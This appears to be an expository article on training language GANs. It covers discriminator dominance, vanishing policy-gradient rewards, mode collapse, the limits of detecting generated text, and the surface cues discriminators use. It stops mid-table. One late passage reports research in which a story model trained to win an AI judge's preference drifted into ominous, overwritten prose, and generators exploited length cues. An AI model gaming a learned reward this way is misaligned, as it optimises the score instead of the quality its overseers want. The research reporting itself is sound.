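# Discriminator dominance, vanishing rewards and mode collapse in language GANs

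## How a language GAN is trained

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from real data rather than from the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, and its early successes came mostly with images. In a language GAN, the generator writes sentences, the discriminator scores them, and the scores determine how the generator's parameters change.

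From 2016 onwards, researchers built many language GANs, hoping to generate more coherent text than the language models of the day could. The training loop repeatedly led to the same problems: the discriminator became too accurate, its scores stopped providing useful information, and the generator's output shrank to a few short, repetitive or generic sentences.

### Likelihood training

Most language GANs start from an ordinary next-token language model, and all of them compete with one. Such a model treats a text $x$ as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ (here usually words) and breaks its probability into steps:

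$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

At each position the network, with parameters $\theta$, outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) looks for the parameters that maximise $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_\theta(x)]$, the average log-probability of real text. Given the start of a real sentence, each update raises the probability of the token that comes next. To generate text, the network samples a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

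The model is trained only on real prefixes but writes from its own, a mismatch called exposure bias. One odd word early in a sentence produces a prefix unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors can build up. A GAN avoids the mismatch because its generator trains on its own sentences. That was the main argument for language GANs, but *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) later concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the complications of adversarial training.

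### The adversarial objective

Write $D(x)$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real, and $p_{\text{gen}}$ for the distribution of the generator's samples. The two networks play a minimax game:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The discriminator's updates raise this quantity by moving $D$ towards 1 on real text and towards 0 on generated text. The generator's updates lower it and can affect only the right-hand term.

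For a fixed generator the best discriminator has a simple form. A given text $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

The ideal discriminator assigns $D^* = 2/3$ to a sentence that is twice as common in real text as in generated text. It measures relative frequency and does not separately measure writing quality. If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, $D^*$ equals 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this exact match is the only global optimum of the game.

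Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges there, under generous assumptions: both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the generator's distribution moves freely in small steps. Real training alternates a few discriminator updates with one generator update, and the discriminator never reaches its optimum. Early in training, when the generator is still poor, the discriminator can reject its samples with high confidence, and then $\log(1-D)$ goes flat and gives the generator little gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this problem in the 2014 paper, and their fix was to train the generator to maximise $\log D$ instead.

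### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Likelihood training and adversarial training punish different mistakes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

and it changes when $p$ and $q$ trade places. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \| p_{\text{gen}})$, averages over real text, so it is large when the generator gives little probability to something that real writers produce. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \| p_{\text{data}})$, averages over generated text and is large when the generator produces things that real writers hardly ever do.

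Suppose there are only two kinds of sentence, A and B. Using natural logarithms:

| Case | Real text | Generated text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator almost drops B | 50% A, 50% B | 99% A, 1% B | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Generator overproduces B | 99% A, 1% B | 50% A, 50% B | 0.64 | 1.61 |

If the generator in the top row dropped B altogether, the forward KL would be infinite, while the reverse KL would rise only to 0.69.

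Maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising forward KL (see, for example, Huszár, 2015, *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*), which heavily penalises a model for leaving out any part of the real distribution. With an ideal discriminator, GAN training instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from the real and from the generated distribution to an even mixture of the two. This divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. It is about 0.22 for the generator that drops B altogether, so the penalty for missing half of the real text is finite and rather modest.

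None of this would matter if the generator could match real text perfectly, because all these divergences would then be zero. *Goal-directed Generation of Discrete Structures with Conditional Generative Models* (2020) notes that the two KL directions have the same ideal minimum but lead to different solutions when the model lacks the capacity to reach it.

### From score to reward

In an image GAN, the generator gets its gradient through the discriminator. The chain rule links the discriminator's score to each pixel, and each pixel to the generator's parameters. With text, the second link fails because each word is sampled. The generator might output a probability of 0.31 for "dog" and 0.29 for "cat", and a random draw then selects one word. After a tiny change to the parameters, the same random number selects either the same word, which leaves the score unchanged, or a different word, which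 makes the score jump. Neither case gives a useful derivative. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in terms of the discriminator's gradient, which specifies a slight change to the output, although the vocabulary probably contains no word that is a slight change from "dog".

Their way round it was to treat the generator as a policy in reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the reward $R(x)$ is the discriminator's score for the finished sentence. A policy gradient needs only the value of the reward, never its derivative. The basic version, an algorithm of 1992 called REINFORCE, rests on the identity

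$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

which follows from $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$. To use it, sample a sentence, find the direction in parameter space that makes the sentence more probable, and move that way in proportion to the reward.

Likelihood training has nearly the same form as adversarial training. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Text Generation*, describe it as imitation learning in which the samples are real sentences and every reward is fixed at 1. In the adversarial phase, the samples come from the generator and only their rewards show which are worth imitating, so the generator learns only from the differences between rewards.

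Those differences are hard to see in a small batch. The reward is a probability, which is never negative, so REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every sampled sentence, even bad ones. Better sentences gain on worse ones only on average over many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, typically a running average of past rewards, so that $R(x) - b$ replaces $R(x)$. With a baseline of 0.25, a sentence scoring 0.30 becomes more probable and one scoring 0.20 becomes less so. Because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)] = 0$, subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged, and a well-chosen constant makes individual estimates less noisy. Subtracting a baseline doesn't widen the gaps between rewards, however. SeqGAN had no baseline. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) used a moving average and reported that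 it helped on some datasets.

### One iteration of SeqGAN

SeqGAN became the template for most later language GANs. Its generator is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads and writes one token at a time, and its discriminator is a convolutional network that scores a whole sentence at once.

Before the loop starts, the generator trains on the real sentences by maximum likelihood until it converges. It then generates a set of sentences, and the discriminator trains to distinguish them from the real ones. Each iteration of the loop then runs as follows.

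1. The generator writes a sentence $y_1, \dots, y_T$.
2. Every token in it needs a reward of its own, but the discriminator can judge only complete sentences. So for each position $t$ before the last, the algorithm keeps the first $t$ tokens and lets a copy of the generator complete the sentence $N$ times. These completions are Monte Carlo rollouts. The average of their discriminator scores, $Q_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(Y^{n})$, is the reward for token $y_t$. If three completions of "a man riding a" score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the final "a" earns 0.4. The last token gets the score of the sentence itself.
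3. The generator's parameters move along $\sum_t Q_t \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, which is REINFORCE with a separate weight for each token.
4. The improved generator writes a fresh set of sentences, as many as there are real ones, and the discriminator trains on the two sets for a few passes.

Rollouts take a lot of computation, since scoring one 20-token sentence with 16 completions per position requires 304 extra samples. Stability depends heavily on how many updates each network gets per round, and practice varied. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a benchmarking platform for text generators, pretrained the generator and discriminator for 80 epochs each, then ran 100 adversarial epochs, each with one generator update and 15 discriminator mini-batches.

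The scheme is closely related to adversarial imitation learning. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) showed that a policy can learn directly from examples of expert behaviour by a method analogous to a GAN. Inverse reinforcement learning seeks the reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), shows how one common form of it becomes a GAN if the discriminator has a particular structure that contains the reward function.

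### The standard test beds

Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN first on an artificial language. They filled an LSTM with random parameters, declared it the true source of the data, and drew 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens from it for training. The sequences mean nothing, but the experimenters can compute exactly how probable any sequence is under this "oracle". The usual score is the negative log-likelihood of generated text,

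$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{oracle}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log p_{\text{oracle}}(x)]$$

where lower is better. Yu and colleagues reported 10.31 for random tokens, 9.04 for likelihood training and 8.74 for SeqGAN. The formula is the reverse KL with the generator's entropy left out, so it takes no account of variety, and Caccia and colleagues object that a model repeating one highly probable sequence would beat better models on it.

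Two collections of real sentences also recur, both small and tidy by the standards of ordinary language modelling. COCO captions are short descriptions of photographs. The usual selection has 10,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing, with 4,682 distinct words and at most 37 words to a sentence. EMNLP2017 News contains sentences from news articles and is used to test longer text. Lu and colleagues kept only sentences made up of the 5,700 most common words, which left 200,000 training sentences of up to 51 words. Versions differ somewhat, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues give the size as 300,000 sentences.

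### How the loop breaks down

Discriminator dominance means that the discriminator separates real from generated text almost perfectly, with $D$ near 1 on almost all real sentences and near 0 on almost all generated ones.

In SeqGAN the reward is $D$ itself, so a dominant discriminator makes the reward signal vanish. The rewards become so nearly equal across samples that the generator can no longer learn from them which samples are better. If three sentences score 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.0002, all three gradients get a weight close to zero, with or without a baseline. *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017) reported severe vanishing of this kind in SeqGAN whenever the discriminator was much stronger than the generator. Yu and colleagues had deliberately produced the same problem by cutting the generator's pretraining to 20 epochs,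 far short of convergence. Adversarial training then improved the generator only slowly and unstably. They attributed this to the discriminator confidently rejecting the near-random output, so that almost every choice of token earned the same low reward.

In mode collapse, the generator loses variety and covers only a small part of the real distribution. At worst, according to Zhu and colleagues, it produces a single sample or a small family of near-copies. The policy gradient favors collapse even when rewards are informative, because against a fixed discriminator, the expected reward $\sum_x p_{\text{gen}}(x) D(x)$ is highest when the generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring sentence. Only the discriminator's next update counteracts this, by lowering that sentence's score.

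A weak reward signal plausibly worsens mode collapse. When rewards barely differ, chance determines which sentences become more probable. Those sentences then appear more often in the samples and are reinforced further, while a sentence the generator no longer produces earns no reward, however highly the discriminator would score it. Guo and colleagues also name mode collapse as a possible result of uninformative feedback.

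Mode collapse can in turn make the discriminator dominant again. If a sentence makes up one in 10,000 real sentences but one in five generated ones, the formula for $D^*$ gives it a score of about 0.0005, even if it is good English. But collapse does not have to follow discriminator dominance. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that it can also result from the opposite imbalance, when the generator trains for too long against a discriminator that has stopped updating, so a weaker discriminator is not necessarily safer.

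## Why real and generated text are easy to tell apart

### The best possible accuracy

Suppose a classifier sees a single text, which is equally likely to be real or generated, and must guess its source. The best strategy is to compare $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ with $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ and pick the source with the larger probability. This is the same as answering "real" whenever the ideal discriminator's score $D^*(x)$ exceeds 1/2. How often the strategy succeeds depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions,

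$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left| p_{\text{data}}(x) - p_{\text{gen}}(x) \right|$$

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. The guess is right with probability $\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\{p_{\text{data}}(x), p_{\text{gen}}(x)\}$. Since $\max\{a,b\} = \frac{1}{2}(a + b + |a-b|)$ and each distribution sums to 1, this comes to

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

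*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the equivalent formula for the smallest possible error, $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$. This error comes from the overlap between the distributions, so a better classifier cannot remove it. The generator in the earlier table that almost drops sentence type B has a TV of 0.49 from real text, so a classifier that sees only the sentence type can be right at most 74.5% of the time.

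If a classifier reaches accuracy $a$ on texts it did not train on, the same relation implies that TV is at least $2a - 1$, apart from sampling error.

### The perfect-discrimination theorems

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed a geometric explanation for why the error of an image GAN's discriminator falls to zero if the discriminator is trained long enough. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into 12,288 pixel values can reach only a thin surface, or manifold, in that space, with at most 100 dimensions. Real images probably also lie close to a low-dimensional manifold. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of outputs it can produce.

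Arjovsky and Bottou proved three results about this situation:

- **Disjoint supports.** If the real and generated data lie in two separate compact sets (closed and bounded ones), there is a smooth discriminator that equals 1 on all the real data and 0 on all the generated data. The proof uses the gap between the sets, where the discriminator has room to fall from 1 to 0.
- **Crossing supports.** A perfect discriminator also exists if the data lie on two closed manifolds that cross, provided that neither fills the whole space, that they do not touch tangentially or run together, and that no single point or thinner slice of either manifold carries any probability of its own. Two curves on a sheet of paper give the idea. They cross at isolated points, and a random point on either curve has zero probability of landing exactly on a crossing.
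- **Maximal divergences.** Under the conditions for crossing supports, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals its maximum, $\log 2$, and both KL divergences are infinite. This holds however close together the manifolds lie.

They also proved that a tiny random shift of the two manifolds almost surely prevents them from aligning perfectly, so they considered it safe to assume in practice that the manifolds don't. The perfect discriminator's output is constant around almost every data point, so it gives an image generator no gradient.

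Their experiment used DCGAN, a standard convolutional image GAN. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. It did so even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose images already looked very good.

### Soft outputs and sampled words

The theorems fit one family of language GANs well. In *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language* (2017), the generator gives the discriminator a vector of probabilities over the vocabulary for each position, instead of picking a word. Real sentences are given as one-hot vectors, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues likewise trained a character-level generator without sampling, on sequences of 32 characters.

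With a vocabulary of three words, a real "dog" might be $(1, 0, 0)$ and a generated one $(0.97, 0.02, 0.01)$. The softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, never produces an exact 1, so the supports of the real and generated distributions do not overlap. The discriminator can tell the two apart by checking whether the largest entry equals 1, without considering the words at all. *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation* (2019) describes this weakness and addresses it by passing the real sentences through an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, so that they become soft vectors like the generated ones.

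SeqGAN and its successors sample actual words, which removes this giveaway and also breaks the theorems' assumptions. A softmax language model gives every token some probability at every step. It therefore gives some probability to every string within its vocabulary and length limit, including every real sentence of that kind. The supports overlap, $D^*$ stays below 1 on all those sentences, and perfect accuracy is impossible. (Some sampling methods cut off the improbable tokens. The generator then cannot write certain real sentences at all, and an ideal discriminator could recognise those with certainty.)

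But overlap of this sort may make little practical difference. In *Distributional Discrepancy*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 on EMNLP news sentences, which average about 20 words, and treated its output as the real data, much as Yu and colleagues had done with their random LSTM. This let them compute a sentence's probability under both the source and a generator. They compared the source with ten generators, which were LSTMs and other GPT-2 models trained on between 20% and 100% of the source's 300,000 training sentences. The total variation distance (TV) between source and generator ranged from 0.935 for the best generator to 0.994 for the worst. An ideal classifier would therefore be right between 97% and 99.7% of the time, even though every generator gave every sentence some probability.

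### Small differences add up

Small differences in word frequency can add up to such a large total variation (TV) distance over many tokens. Suppose a cue, such as a common word, appears at a rate of 0.10 per token in human text and 0.15 in generated text. A classifier that sees one token can be at most 52.5% accurate. With $n$ tokens, it can count how often the cue appears and compare the count with a threshold.

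If the tokens are independent, the gap between the expected counts is $0.05n$, while the standard deviations are $0.300\sqrt{n}$ for human text and $0.357\sqrt{n}$ for generated text. The gap grows faster than the noise. A threshold that lies the same number of standard deviations, $z$, from both averages gives

$$z = \frac{0.05\,n}{(0.300 + 0.357)\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.076\sqrt{n}$$

and under the normal approximation the accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

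| Tokens | Expected count, human | Expected count, generated | $z$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 0.34 | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 0.76 | 78% |
| 500 | 50 | 75 | 1.70 | 96% |

Using exact binomial probabilities changes these figures by less than one percentage point. A discriminator can also combine cues. Ten independent cues of this strength in a 20-token sentence provide as much evidence as one cue in 200 tokens, which is enough for about 86% accuracy.

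If the generator halves the difference in rates, the classifier needs roughly four times as much text to perform as well. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. When samples are drawn independently from the same source, the TV between real and generated sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially as the sets grow. The number of samples needed for a given level of performance scales with $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, where TV is the distance for a single sample.

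They were answering a more pessimistic argument in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues had estimated the TV between GPT-2 models and WebText, the web pages GPT-2 learned from. At every sequence length they tested, the estimate fell as the models grew, and they concluded that reliable detection would become increasingly difficult. The two results are compatible because a better generator lowers TV at a given length, while a longer text raises it.

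Real tokens are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent samples and found that dependence raises the number of samples required. Schnell adds that a longer text never increases the best possible classifier's error, but that the error reaches zero only if the sources keep differing as the text goes on.

The experiments do show that longer text is clearly easier to detect. Chakraborty and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random generated text as more machine-like than a random human one. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, their estimate for the best possible detector rose from 58% with single words to 97% with six-word sequences. Part of that rise is probably an artefact. They used 500 human passages from each dataset, and most six-word sequences in a sample of that size occur only once, so even two sets of human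 passages would look very different by this measure. Their tests with existing detectors avoid this problem, and AUROC still rose from around 50% to 90% with longer input.

*ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray et al., 2020) separated the effect of length from that of exposure bias. One discriminator judged sequences written entirely by a generator, while another judged human-written sequences in which the generator had supplied only the last token. Accuracy was the same at the start, then rose faster for the fully generated text, as exposure bias would predict. The discriminator still did well when only one token was generated, so exposure bias cannot be the whole explanation.

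### Memorising finite data

A discriminator trains on finite samples, and these can be perfectly separable even when the distributions are identical. Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, worked out the best discriminator for two such samples of equal size. For every text in them it computes

$$D_n(x) = \frac{\text{copies of } x \text{ among the real samples}}{\text{copies of } x \text{ in both sets}}$$

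and for all other texts its score is arbitrary. If no sentence occurs in both sets, every real sentence scores 1 and every generated one scores 0. Sinn and Rawat consider this a simpler explanation of vanishing gradients than the geometry of manifolds, since it needs no assumption about the number of dimensions.

A finite network only approximates this counting rule. But the COCO training set is small, and the CNN that Cai and colleagues used as a classifier has about 10.5 million parameters, so it could realistically memorise the training sentences. In SeqGAN the generated sentences change every round while the real ones stay the same, so the discriminator could learn to recognise the real training sentences and reject everything else, including new sentences written by people. Memorisation can't be detected from accuracy on the training data, so a fair test must use sentences the discriminator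 has never seen.

### Classifying and generating

The generator also has the harder job. It must reproduce every regularity of real text at once, from word frequencies to whether the end of a sentence fits its beginning, while the discriminator needs to find only one that the generator gets wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (2021), a survey, asserts that the generator's task is generally harder but gives little support for the claim.

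Scialom and colleagues provide better evidence because they used the same network, the 60-million-parameter version of the pretrained model T5, for the generator and the discriminator, so neither had an advantage in size or pretraining. On a summarisation task, the discriminator gave human summaries an average probability of 0.79 of being human, compared with 0.23 for samples from a generator trained by maximum likelihood.

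Still, beating chance is much easier than finding all the differences. When Cai and colleagues used GPT-2's output as the real text, the CNN did not use most of the evidence in the sentences, even after training on 300,000 real and 300,000 generated ones. Its accuracy was only 60% to 72%, while an ideal classifier would have reached about 97% or more. Against the best generator, the CNN was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 96.8% for an ideal classifier.

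### Measured accuracies

In *The Detection of Distributional Discrepancy for Text Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2019) took the generators of SeqGAN and RelGAN (a later language GAN that uses a continuous approximation to sampling) after likelihood pretraining but before adversarial training. They trained each system's discriminator for 10,000 epochs, far longer than is normal for a GAN, and tested it on held-out sentences. Cai and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, ran a similar test with larger generators and SeqGAN's discriminator settings. The table compares their results with the highest figures that Scialom and colleagues cite from earlier work.

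| Source | Generated text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | SeqGAN generator, COCO captions | 71% |
| Chen and colleagues | SeqGAN generator, EMNLP news | 78% |
| Chen and colleagues | RelGAN generator, COCO captions | 82% |
| Chen and colleagues | RelGAN generator, EMNLP news | 76% |
| Cai and colleagues | LSTM, EMNLP news | 66% |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2, EMNLP news | 62% |
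| Earlier work cited by Scialom and colleagues | Long articles; abstractive summaries | about 97% |

When Cai and colleagues trained the generators on only a fifth of the data, detection accuracy rose to 75% for the LSTM and 72% for GPT-2, so weaker generators were easier to recognise. The paper also mentions a classifier that exceeded 95% accuracy on news generated by a large transformer, compared with about 70% for human judges.

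On single sentences, the discriminators fell well short of dominance. After convergence, Chen and colleagues' SeqGAN discriminator gave real news sentences an average score of about 0.7 and generated ones about 0.3. The table shows nearly perfect separation only for articles and summaries. Those tests used different discriminators as well as different texts, so length alone may not explain the gap. RelGAN's short captions were in fact easier to recognise than its longer news sentences.

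Chen and colleagues converted the discriminator's accuracy $a$ into TV by the formula $2a - 1$ and expected the result to be, if anything, too high. In a later experiment by Cai and colleagues, the estimate was instead too low, at 0.19 for a true TV of 0.935. The measure is still useful for comparisons. When Chen and colleagues updated the SeqGAN generator with the discriminator's feedback, the discrepancy on captions, measured with a newly trained discriminator, rose from 0.42 to between 0.44 and 0.72. The discrepancy also did not shrink over successive rounds of ordinary adversarial training in SeqGAN or RelGAN.

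### Short texts and unfamiliar sources

All these accuracies come from tests on older models, and they do not carry over to detectors that must judge text from any source. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven public detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, so the AI's edits made the essays look more human to the detectors. Schnell cautions that these results may not hold for current systems. Another team trained detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a university admissions test, and reported that they could distinguish these essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly.

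Neither human writing nor AI writing has a single distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) starts from a known limit: the share of generated texts that a detector catches, minus the share of human texts it wrongly flags, is at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. A general-use detector faces this limit for many pairs of writers and models, and some pairs may have very similar distributions. Paraphrasing can make them more similar. In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, it reduced one detector's performance by about 15%, though longer texts still helped.

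A GAN discriminator works under much easier conditions, with one fixed collection of real text, one generator and as many generated samples as it needs. It can still fail when that generator writes in an unfamiliar way. Scialom and colleagues showed this by changing the sampling temperature. At temperature 0 the generator always picks the most probable token, at 1 it samples from its learned probabilities, and at infinity it picks tokens uniformly at random. The entries below are the average probabilities the discriminator assigns to a summary being human, so low values in the last three columns are correct.

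| Discriminator trained on | Human | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Infinite temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Infinite temperature | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The discriminator trained on infinite-temperature samples had seen only random strings, so it accepted almost anything orderly as human. Training on all three temperatures corrected these errors but lowered the score for human summaries. The second row matters most for language GANs, which usually train on samples at temperature 1. Their discriminators may be least reliable on the generator's most probable outputs, which many applications use.

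## Which surface features discriminators rely on

A discriminator is trained only to separate real from generated text, so it can lower its loss by using any consistent difference between the two, even one that no reader would notice or mind. Word frequencies are much easier to learn than whether a story makes sense, and a discriminator that relies on them can do well while learning little about coherence. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model solves its training task through a simple feature that happens to correlate with the right answer.

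If a discriminator uses a single feature, such as caption length, the formula for the ideal discriminator compares how common each length is in real and generated text. If twelve-word captions make up 10% of the real text and 5% of the generated text, each one scores 0.67. If eight-word captions make up 5% of the real text and 15% of the generated text, each one scores 0.25. A garbled twelve-word caption therefore scores higher than a good eight-word one, and a generator trained on these scores shifts towards twelve-word captions.

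### Word probabilities and ranks

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) assumes that text generators mostly choose words that are likely under a language model, while people regularly write unlikely ones. The tool runs a language model over a text and records each word's probability, its rank among all possible words, and the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one word.

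GLTR compared 50 articles from each of six sources. Three sources were generated (GPT-2 with two sampling settings and the *Washington Post*'s automated reporting system), and three were human (children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts). A simple classifier was trained on four of the sources and tested on the other two. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 using only the number of words in each of four ranges of a language model's ranked predictions, and 0.63 using counts of the individual words instead. The human texts used words outside the model's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as the generated ones.

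People don't normally use word rank to detect generated text. In a test with 35 students, accuracy was 54% on plain texts and 72% once a tool coloured each word by rank. Such cues can also reverse. Gehrmann and colleagues found low entropy in generated text, the opposite of a 2008 result, and attribute the reversal to better language models.

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) got much weaker results from the same four-range method, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.56. They suspect that the choice of human text explains the gap, because theirs resembled GPT-2's training data, whereas GLTR's came from other genres. If so, GLTR's classifier was partly recognising genre. Their result for texts generated only from GPT-2's top 40 guesses is still puzzling. Human text often includes words ranked outside the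 top 100, so the rank ranges should have separated the two almost perfectly.

### Artefacts of sampling

In their main experiment, Ippolito and colleagues compared three ways of sampling from GPT-2. Untruncated sampling uses the model's full probabilities. Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, with $k = 40$ here. Nucleus or top-p sampling allows the most probable tokens up to a total probability of $p$, with $p = 0.96$ here. For each method they trained a classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, on up to 250,000 generated samples and as many excerpts of human web text. They also tested university students who had worked through ten examples.

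| Sampling method | BERT classifier | Word counts only | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 59% | 71% |

These accuracies are for excerpts of 192 tokens. Top-k text was the easiest for the classifiers to detect and the hardest for the students. The students saw only 50 generated excerpts per method, so the smaller gap between nucleus and untruncated text may be chance. Removing improbable words prevents many of the odd statements that readers notice, such as a passage that called Atlanta the information hub of the nation's capital, but it also makes common words too common. Top-k sampling put up to 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, while in human text the same share was spread over at least 1,100 tokens.

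An even cruder shortcut was the first token. Without a prompt, top-k text always begins with one of the same 40 tokens, and a classifier that saw only two tokens was about 90% accurate. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the generator had to continue from a single human-written token.

*DetectGPT* (2023) also found that both kinds of truncation made detection easier on average, and attributes this to the higher average probability of the remaining words. In *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2021), top-k text was easier to detect than nucleus text. SeqGAN samples from the full distribution, so this artefact would not appear in the text its discriminator receives. But the experiments show that text can become both more convincing to people and easier for a classifier to detect.

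### Length, repetition and style

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for detectors, built from the output of 11 language models in eight domains, including news, recipes and poetry. Its statistics show how many simple cues are available to a detector. In the table below, Self-BLEU measures how much texts from the same source overlap, so a high value means repetitive output. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model (here LLaMA 7B) predicts a text, on average. The figures for each model pool several sampling settings.

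| Source | Average tokens | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 379 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-2 | 385 | 23.9 | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT | 329 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Mistral | 370 | 19.1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral, chat version | 288 | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| MPT | 379 | 22.1 | 14.0 |
| MPT, chat version | 219 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

GPT-2's texts are about as long as human ones but three times as repetitive by this measure. Texts from the chat version of MPT are much shorter than human ones and also less repetitive. A rule that detects one model's text can therefore fail on another's, or even label human text as machine-written and machine text as human.

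Discriminators have relied on length as a misleading cue during training. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write stories, with part of the reward coming from a co-trained discriminator. When the discriminator read full stories rather than summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories swung up and down during training. The paper also lists word choice and formatting as differences a discriminator could exploit, but its evidence concerns length. *Judge the Judges* (Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 2017 dialogue discriminator by Kannan and Vinyals favoured longer replies and rarer words. The dialogue model being evaluated tended to give common responses.

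Chat models add a recognisable style. Dugan and colleagues found that chat versions were easier to detect than the base models they came from. Binoculars, a detector based on how predictable a text is, caught 62% of texts from Mistral's base version and 92% from its chat version. This fits the lower perplexity of the chat version's output, but it doesn't show which words or phrases are responsible.

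Damani and colleagues tested a model trained only to make an AI judge prefer its stories to human ones. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other models' stories. Another language model assigned these labels, so the exact shares depend on its judgement. A discriminator that sees thousands of stories can learn that ominous ones are usually generated, even though a single ominous story would give a reader no reason to suspect a machine.

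### How well the cues transfer

A classifier that has learned something general about human writing should still work when the generator, the subject or the sampling method changes. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) tested this with 37 sampling settings for one model, Llama-3.2-3B. The table compares some of its results with those of Ippolito et al. and Dugan et al.

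| What changed | Study | Higher result | Lower result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling method | Ippolito and colleagues | 90% (top-k) | 44% (untruncated) |
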